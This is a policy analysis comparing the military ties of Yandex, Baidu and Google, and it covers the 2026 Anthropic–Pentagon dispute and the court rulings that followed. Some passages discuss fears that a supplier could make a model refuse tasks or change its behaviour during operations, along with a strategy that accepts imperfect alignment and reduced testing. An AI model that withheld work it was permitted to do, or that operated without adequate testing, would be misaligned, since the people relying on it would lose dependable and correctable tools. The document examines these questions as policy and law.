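In January 2024, Hong Kong's South China Morning Post reported on an academic paper from the PLA's Information Engineering University. The researchers gave Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, a simulated scenario in which the United States attacked Libyan forces and asked it to plan the Libyan response, according to an Associated Press account in The Week's *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked* (2024). The university was affiliated with the Strategic Support Force, then a branch of the PLA, according to Blair's *US “will probably sanction” Baidu despite Chinese military AI denials* (2024).

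The newspaper at first described a "physical link" between Ernie Bot and the PLA (LatestLY, *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked*), which suggested that Baidu had connected its system to a military one. Baidu said that it had "no knowledge of the research project". In a later announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, *Response to Media Reports* (2024), the company said that it had not collaborated with the paper's authors or their institutions or provided them with any tailored service. It added that the authors had used functions open to any member of the public and that the newspaper had corrected its report.

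Baidu's denial of a link to the PLA is convincing, even though the company had an interest in making it. A listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in a formal announcement, and the experiment required only typing questions into a public chatbot. Baidu also said the paper mentioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which case the reasoning in the first news reports would have linked OpenAI to the PLA too.

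The paper is therefore an example of military use without the firm's consent. Unlike the PLA-linked work on Meta's Llama, it relied on an online service, so Baidu could in principle have looked for and closed military accounts. But it would have struggled to recognise a researcher who signed up as an ordinary user.

### Party branches, maps and purchases

In May 2025 the chairmen of two congressional committees asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to act against Chinese companies on American stock exchanges. In their letter, they called Baidu "a core enabler" of China's surveillance system and military-civil fusion strategy. The chairmen wanted the companies delisted, so they had reason to present every tie as serious.

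According to the letter, Baidu set up a Communist Party committee in 2011 with the support of its chief executive, Robin Li. The committee has 10 branches and more than 2,500 party members among roughly 40,000 employees. Li has also served on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body. But the letter also notes that party branches are typical of Chinese companies.

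The evidence of military work is weaker. The letter puts a company in the military-civil fusion system if it supplies the military or its end users, or buys from them. The clearest example for Baidu is its purchase of high-performance computers from Sugon, which the United States has sanctioned for aiding China's nuclear weapons programme. Baidu's national deep-learning laboratory is a closer research tie, because one of the partners is Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research. But the laboratory's subjects, such as biometrics and human-computer interaction, also have many civilian uses. The letter's profile of Baidu does not describe any sale to the PLA.

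The chairmen also tick a box indicating that the state holds a golden share in Baidu. They explain what kind of state-linked entities acquired such shares in Alibaba's subsidiaries and what powers the shares carried, but they give no such details for Baidu, so the claim is too vague to compare with the documented share in Yandex.

The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) made a more limited claim. It put Baidu on the 1260H list for its affiliation with the industry ministry and the body that manages state-owned companies, and cited no tie to the PLA. Baidu (2026) replied that it was "neither a Chinese military company nor a military-civil fusion contributor". The second part of that denial is hard to reconcile with the Nanjing ceremony, where Baidu's partner described their joint work as fusion. That part could still be true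 today if the laboratory has closed or never did much, but Baidu's statement does not mention the laboratory.

Public procurement evidence suggests that Baidu is not currently one of the PLA's favoured suppliers of language models. Neither the Reuters article on the 2025 tenders for DeepSeek and Qwen nor the five notices from 2024 to 2026 published by the House committees mention Baidu. One likely reason is that DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that a unit can run on a closed network. The PLA may still use Baidu's technology under unpublished contracts.

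### Google leaves Project Maven

Google's early work for the Pentagon is easier to trace because its employees made it public. Under Project Maven, the company helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse video from surveillance drones. The Pentagon used the results in choosing targets, so employees who thought of themselves as building consumer products found that their company was contributing to military strikes.

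In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's military contract, and several resigned. Google's leaders at first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google also published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. For some years afterwards it was wary of defence projects in general.

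Yandex had to negotiate with the Kremlin before it could change its owners. Google gave up a lucrative military contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven because its staff objected, and the US government did not stop it from leaving. But the project continued with other suppliers.

### Google returns to military work

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website in February 2025. Five months later, it was one of four AI developers that signed agreements with the Pentagon's AI office.

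In early 2026 Google still turned down some military work. It had entered the Pentagon's $100 million contest for technology to control drone swarms but dropped out in February after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web, which cited Bloomberg. Commercial language models remained in the contest after Google left, because Applied Intuition's entry relied on an OpenAI model.

Two months later Google was negotiating to put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 27 April more than 600 employees called on the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google confirmed the next day that it had signed the agreement. It lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" and provides access through an API,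 which lets the military's own software send requests to the model.

Google can therefore refuse to build a drone controller and still supply a model that someone else connects to one. The Next Web says this distinction may mean little on a classified network. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Gemini is too large and slow to run on a small drone. Like OpenAI's models, however, it could still help at an earlier stage.

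### What Google agreed to

The agreement states that Gemini "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not require the Pentagon to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, added that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that prevents the government from doing something lawful it wants to do. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, said the company had accepted that it "can't veto usage".

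Bullock thinks that OpenAI's contract offers some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but he cautions that less of that contract is public and that other clauses may weaken the guarantee. Google's terms therefore look more permissive than OpenAI's, though outsiders can't compare the full texts.

The staff letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, but Google did not change course. It told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told the magazine that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organise. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal. Both are critics of Google's military work, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. By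 then, Google's competitors had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them.

By late 2026 Google was one of eight companies with agreements to put AI on classified networks, but it is unclear how much the armed forces use Gemini compared with its rivals. The Pentagon's research chief praised ChatGPT and Grok when he described the move away from Claude.

### The three firms compared

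The table shows what is publicly known about the three companies' ties to the state. "Not established" means the evidence above is inconclusive.

| Channel | Yandex | Baidu | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Golden share from 2009, with wider veto powers from 2019; Kremlin official oversaw the search for buyers for the 2024 sale | Congressional chairmen allege a golden share but give no details | No known state stake |
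| Legal duties to assist | Liability for the news it shows; authorities can read users' e-mails | Broad duty to support intelligence work | Surveillance laws can compel it to hand over data; unclear whether emergency powers could make it change a model |
| Personnel and party ties | Two board members nominated by the foundation; representatives on Putin's AI commission | Party committee with 10 branches; chief executive has served on a political advisory body | Former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired a national AI commission |
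| Procurement contracts | Not established | Sales to the PLA not established | Project Maven; 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million; 2026 classified agreement |
| Shared infrastructure and data | User data reached police and security services; military use not established | 2018 laboratory with CETC, output unknown; maps used in Xinjiang policing | Agreement to provide Gemini on classified networks; cloud cleared for secret work |
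| Use without the firm's consent | Not established | PLA university researchers used Ernie Bot | Not established |

Yandex's documented ties are mostly in the first three rows, which cover the ways a state can control a company. Google's strongest ties are contracts and classified networks, through which a military uses a company's technology. The Pentagon got access to Gemini without owning shares in Google or appointing anyone to its board. It had money and several competing suppliers, and it had shown with Anthropic that it would punish a company that refused its terms. Google's case is good evidence that armed forces can get a great deal from a company the state does not control.

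The opposite claim, that a state can control a company its army hardly uses, is harder to prove. Yandex may be an example, but too little is known about its military work to be sure. Baidu offers some support for the claim. China has far broader legal powers over Baidu than the United States has over Google, yet the PLA asks for DeepSeek and Qwen in its published notices. Chinese officials may never have tried to use those powers on Baidu, since the PLA can download good models from other companies for free.

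The Kremlin's aims may also explain part of the difference. Its known demands on Yandex concerned foreign shareholders, news and personal data, which all affect political control inside Russia. A veto over share sales serves those aims but does little to produce a better targeting system. The struggle over Yandex also drove away engineers who might have helped build such a system.

American contracts are easier to find than Russian or Chinese ones, so the table probably exaggerates the gap in military use. If the Russian army turned out to rely heavily on Yandex, the company would be an example of both tight state control and heavy military use. Google would still be evidence that a military can get a company's most advanced models without such control.

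## Can an AI firm refuse its own military?

An American AI firm can decline to work for the Pentagon. Google did so in 2018 and lost little apart from the contract. In 2026 Anthropic instead tried to keep supplying the military while forbidding two uses of its models. The government declared the company a risk to national security, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the declaration was punishment for speaking out. Russian and Chinese firms are probably less free to refuse, but there is far less evidence about what happens when they try.

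### How Anthropic became a military supplier

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

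By January 2026 the terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

These two limits depended on the Pentagon's willingness to keep to them. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not change a model or shut it down after handing it over.

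### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract.

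Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended each limit differently in e-mails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, because a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address". If so, a promise to obey the law would do little to protect Americans. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

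Two incidents made Michael suspicious. He says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

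Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar its products from military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military needed it.

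Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the government had never before publicly applied the supply chain risk label to an American company.

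Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and it was much narrower than his announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, the day the designation letter reached Anthropic. He sent Amodei new contract language that day and wrote that they were "very close here".

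### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently. This led to two cases because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the newer law, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

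| | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
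| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Within three weeks, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under Section 3252. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

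### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

The government's case before Lin rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted detailed evidence that it had no such access and could change Claude only by training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government did not dispute this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot easily inspect.

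The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin ruled that the company did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, and she thought officials had acted as though they did not believe it was one. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential under the Defense Production Act, and agencies were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model.

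Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Michael had complained in his memo that the company had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because the two limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised Claude, and officials had mentioned a supply chain risk only after the argument became public.

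She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott Anthropic, and that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Her ruling struck down the Section 3252 designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

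### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, a company can be a supply chain risk if it uses its control over what its product will do to withhold a function, even if it is not hostile or secretive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

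Anthropic argued that it had no way to interfere with models already in military hands. Katsas wrote in response that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It would need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves through training.

This is a more plausible danger than the remote shutdown that Michael described. A new model might refuse a task that the old one performed, and testing might miss the change. But every AI company trains its own models, so the Pentagon's other suppliers pose the same danger. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that is also true of the models that replaced Claude. Anthropic differed from the other suppliers by openly insisting on limits the Pentagon had rejected.

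Katsas also rejected the free speech claim, concluding that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion.

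Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years before February, and Katsas that it had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for just as long. But Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's new demand and argued its case in public at almost the same time, so the timing can't show which led to the designation. Michael's memo doesn't settle the question either, because he complained about both.

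Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, addressing only the meaning of the 2018 law. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Both describe hostile acts, so she thought Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the law did not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked.

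Henderson also wrote that, as a result of the ruling, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". This is arguably the ruling's main practical consequence, and any supplier would notice it when negotiating a contract.

The two rulings are partly compatible. Katsas wrote that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. But the judges disagree about free speech. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, while the wider bans remain blocked.

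On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

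### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Voters can remove a president and Congress can change what the armed forces may do, but neither can replace Anthropic's management. If every supplier set its own rules, an officer planning an operation would have to follow several companies' policies as well as the law, and a new chief executive at any of those companies could rewrite its policy. Disagreements about what a policy means might arise during combat, when there is no time to negotiate.

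A firm's refusal becomes more dangerous once the military depends on its products. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Katsas raised a similar concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

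A company that builds a model may know better than its customer where the model fails. If an engineer thinks a system is unsafe for some purpose, the Pentagon should want to know before soldiers rely on the system. A supplier that expects punishment for setting limits has a reason to keep such doubts to itself. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage "professional debate" about the technology's risks. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

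The promise to stay within the law also offers little protection where the law is out of date or the Pentagon can change the rules itself. Congress could fix this, but AI may develop faster than Congress legislates. Until it does, a supplier's refusal can be one of the few outside checks on a new military use of AI.

Anthropic's argument from expertise is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because engineers can test whether Claude reliably distinguishes a soldier from a civilian. The company also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it would presumably object to mass surveillance even if Claude did it perfectly, because it considers mass surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. That is a political judgement, and Thayer has a good case that elected officials should make it.

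But the argument for elected control mainly supports the Pentagon's right to buy from another company. Anthropic never disputed that right, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. The argument is a much weaker justification for a ban that led the head of the federal housing finance regulator to drop Claude, or for an order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Those steps punished Anthropic but did not give soldiers a more dependable model.

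It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's punishment has deterred other companies. OpenAI and Google both agreed to broad lawful-use terms in 2026, possibly because they feared similar treatment. But they had already dropped earlier restrictions on military work, and they had commercial reasons to take Anthropic's place.

### Refusing in China and Russia

American firms have faced very different consequences for refusing the military. Google let one contract end and later withdrew from a drone contest, and it is not known to have been punished for either. Anthropic's refusal was a more urgent problem for the Pentagon because the military was already using the company's model in combat.

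The Chinese state has shown that it can punish technology founders quickly, though the best-known cases did not involve military work. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Days later the authorities halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, that of his payments company, Ant Group. Ma then stayed out of public view for almost three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position, and the company publicly accepted the penalty. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

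The ride-hailing company Didi had a similar experience. It sold shares in New York in June 2021, reportedly despite regulators' concerns about data security. Within days, the authorities opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York Stock Exchange the following year and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

Beijing later became friendlier to private entrepreneurs. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met a group of them that included Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. But a founder who received a request from the PLA would still know what had happened to Ma. Regulators could investigate a company's data handling or market share without mentioning the military or using the intelligence law.

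In both Ma's case and Anthropic's, a government acted against a company soon after its leader had criticised officials, but the companies then had very different options. Anthropic won a court order against most of the measures within a month, whereas Alibaba thanked its regulator for the penalty and promised to comply.

No Chinese AI developer is widely known to have openly rejected a PLA request, though some may have refused privately. The robot maker Unitree came closest in 2022, when it joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in an open letter pledging not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers using a robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's and had a rifle on its back. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. The pledge concerned the company's own conduct, and the PLA could have bought the robot from a dealer.

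Russian law goes further. A July 2022 statute lets the government introduce special economic measures under which companies may not refuse contracts to supply military operations abroad. It is unclear whether officials have used it against an AI developer. Explaining a refusal in public is also dangerous, because since March 2022 Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, condemned the war from Israel after giving up his posts at the company.

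### What Anthropic's refusal achieved

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it kept its limits. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026). In September Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Both figures come from the Pentagon, which wanted the switch to look easy.

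The military kept using Claude in combat while preparing to remove it, even though the Pentagon had formally called it a threat to national security. American forces relied heavily on Claude to choose targets in the war with Iran, mainly through Maven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon cancelled an operation, a weapon or a surveillance programme because of Anthropic's refusal. It is also not publicly known whether the Pentagon had a specific plan to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. The replacement suppliers say they do not control military decisions. In March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff "You don't get to weigh in on that", referring to which military operations they might approve of or oppose, according to a CNBC transcript quoted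 on Techdirt's *anthropic* page.

The dispute may have slightly affected what a competitor agreed to. After a public backlash against its Pentagon deal, OpenAI added wording to the agreement against surveillance of Americans. Far fewer people would have been paying attention to that clause without Anthropic's refusal.

The financial cost to Anthropic is uncertain. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. But Lin then largely blocked the measures, and the government cited reports that the company's revenue had kept growing.

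The Pentagon has also made future refusals less effective by buying from several companies at once. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon needed months to replace Claude. If another supplier insists on a limit, its competitors' models may already be running on the same networks.

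## Does closer integration make military AI arrive sooner, and does it change what is built?

Commercial contracts have helped the Pentagon get frontier models to more than half of its staff within a year. Whether state control of AI companies speeds up military AI is much less clear. China has the broadest powers over its AI firms, yet many Chinese defence experts worry that the PLA trails the US military in fielding AI. Some of Russia's quickest advances began with volunteers outside the state's purchasing system. Ties between AI companies and the military have a clearer effect on which tools armed forces use, because a military that buys commercial AI mostly gets what companies already know how to make.

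### How to tell ties from war, money and chips

An army can adopt AI quickly for reasons that have little to do with its ties to firms, such as a war, a large budget or good access to chips. All three applied to the United States in 2026, so its lead over China in using frontier models doesn't show that its contracts with AI firms are the cause.

Comparisons within one country are more informative. If ties to firms matter, a military should use more AI soon after it signs a new supplier and less after it loses one. If war is the main cause, two countries fighting each other should speed up at similar rates, even if their ties to firms are very different. If money is the main cause, well-funded programmes should move faster than poorly funded ones that use the same suppliers. A shortage of chips should mostly lead to smaller models and simpler functions.

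The same caution applies to claims that closer ties with AI firms change what militaries build. A navy that fears submarines will ask for AI that finds them, whoever its suppliers are. Ties are a more likely cause when a military's needs stay the same but the products it chooses change with its suppliers.

### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI, starting with Google's Gemini. Before then, about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI. They relied on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere, the senior official James Mazol said at a conference (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

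In a memo published by Lawfare, a national security law site, Hegseth told staff to make AI part of their "battle rhythm every single day". DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had not yet issued full guides or formal training. Even so, the portal had more than a million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Mazol put the total at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel by September 2026.

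Officials have given different figures for regular use. Emil Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Three months later, Mazol thought that about half a million used it "pretty much every day". That same week, a top official gave a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The officials may have counted users in different ways. Even Mazol's half a million is about six times the number of people who had used generative AI in the department at all before the portal opened.

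This is the best evidence from any of the three countries that a commercial tie brought AI into wide use sooner. The war with Iran started in February, too late to explain the launch or much of the early uptake. Hegseth's order probably contributed a good deal, but he gave it to his own workforce and needed no control over Google to do so. The figures are weak evidence of fighting power, because staff use the portal largely for office work such as research and writing documents.

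### Slower than the tools at home

Some officials find GenAI.mil far behind the tools they can buy themselves. One who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect other software to GenAI.mil, use it inside an e-mail inbox or build agents with it.

That last complaint is odd because Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, had told Congress in May that the platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Perhaps the official meant agents that can act inside other programs, while many of the 60,000 were chatbots set up for one task. The comparison of 20 minutes with four hours is one person's estimate.

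New suppliers have been slow to arrive. The Pentagon announced in February that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, its generative AI portal, and in June OpenAI expected it to launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It launched on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. xAI's Grok joined the same day. The military version of ChatGPT started with basic functions such as chat and file handling, and the Pentagon said that more would follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

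A supplier already on the network can deliver updates much faster. Officials said one version of Gemini, for example, took four days to integrate. The slow step therefore seems to be approving a new company's system to hold sensitive military data. Closer state control of OpenAI would not have removed the need for that approval.

Computing power may become a bigger constraint. Stanley said in September that AI "is getting put into everything" and that neither the Pentagon nor industry had enough capacity to run it all. The Pentagon plans data centres on military land, the largest drawing at least 100 megawatts, but new facilities normally take three to five years. In the meantime, the Pentagon is using companies' existing capacity, so here the tie to industry does save time.

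### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth tried to force the pace with a six-page AI strategy, which he signed on 9 January 2026. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI that does not quite behave as intended. The strategy, published by the Department of War (2026), set several deadlines:

- Each military department, command and agency had 30 days to name at least three AI projects of its own to speed up.
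- Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to give their first demonstration with real users.
- Pentagon buyers had 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services.
- Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. Buyers are to treat this as a main criterion when choosing a model.

The seven projects include a contest to find new ways of fighting with AI, agents that help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and GenAI.mil. Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

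Setting deadlines doesn't guarantee that the Pentagon will meet them. This was its third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). That suggests the earlier two had left much undone. Stanley told Congress that his office had launched all seven projects by May and cut the time it takes to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days. He was defending his own office, and awarding a contract faster doesn't mean the product will arrive sooner, but companies that once waited years for a contract would certainly notice the change.

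The strategy also aims to save time by removing checks. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He had also halved the staff of the office that oversees operational weapons testing, according to Brennan Center research cited in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. If American military AI now arrives sooner, reduced testing may be part of the reason, and a government can reduce testing with or without close ties to AI firms.

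### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System took far longer than GenAI.mil to become useful in combat. It grew out of a project that started in 2017, when intelligence analysts spent 16-hour days watching drone video. Stanley says engineers soon produced models that could pick out objects in the video, but that the models were of little use to analysts who were still moving between PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens. Progress came after engineers joined military units, studied how the units worked and built software around their decisions.

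During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Stanley said in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft and ammunition, and it does not measure how many targets were correctly chosen.

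War quickly increased the use of Maven. Stanley reported that the number of users quadrupled and the data consumed each day rose eightfold during the campaign. He put the number of users at more than 50,000, and by September another Pentagon official put it above 100,000, according to an article by Harper. Some of that growth would have happened in peacetime, because the Pentagon had already expanded Palantir's contract. But commanders facing thousands of targets had a stronger reason to learn the software than an office worker does.

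Years of work with commercial engineers meant that Maven was ready when the fighting started, and the war then led to its wider use. The war also showed that commanders needed a better way to plan operations around the munitions they would have over 90 days, Stanley said at a conference covered by Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Maven now handles logistics and budget data as well, and has replaced between six and ten older systems.

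Use of Maven kept growing even though the Pentagon broke with Anthropic and replaced Claude. Having several capable suppliers seems to matter more than a close relationship with any one of them.

### Chinese deadlines and Chinese obstacles

The PLA often asks for results within three to six months, according to CSET's study of Chinese requests for proposals, the notices in which the PLA invites companies to bid on work it wants done. Most of the requests had small budgets. CSET thinks this suggests that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail.

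Six months is fast for any military, but it is only the time allowed in a request. CSET could not tell whether the requests led to working systems or whether units adopted them. The figure is also not comparable to the Pentagon's 45 days, which covers only the award of a contract. Many of the Chinese notices also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes young companies even though such companies have done much of the best work in the field.

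*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET study of writing by Chinese specialists, describes their concerns about how the PLA collects and manages data, the quality of its sensors and weak standards for testing. Many of the specialists also have misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in military settings at all. CSET notes that the US military appears to share some of the PLA's other problems, such as securing networks and keeping communications working in a major war.

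Data is probably the hardest of these to fix by decree. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises a Foreign Affairs essay by three CSET researchers, reports that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of the datasets it needs, such as classified images of military equipment and the electronic signatures of different radars. Ordering every AI company in China to help would not supply data from combat the PLA hasn't experienced. The United States has two decades of such data, and Hegseth's strategy names it as one of America's main advantages.

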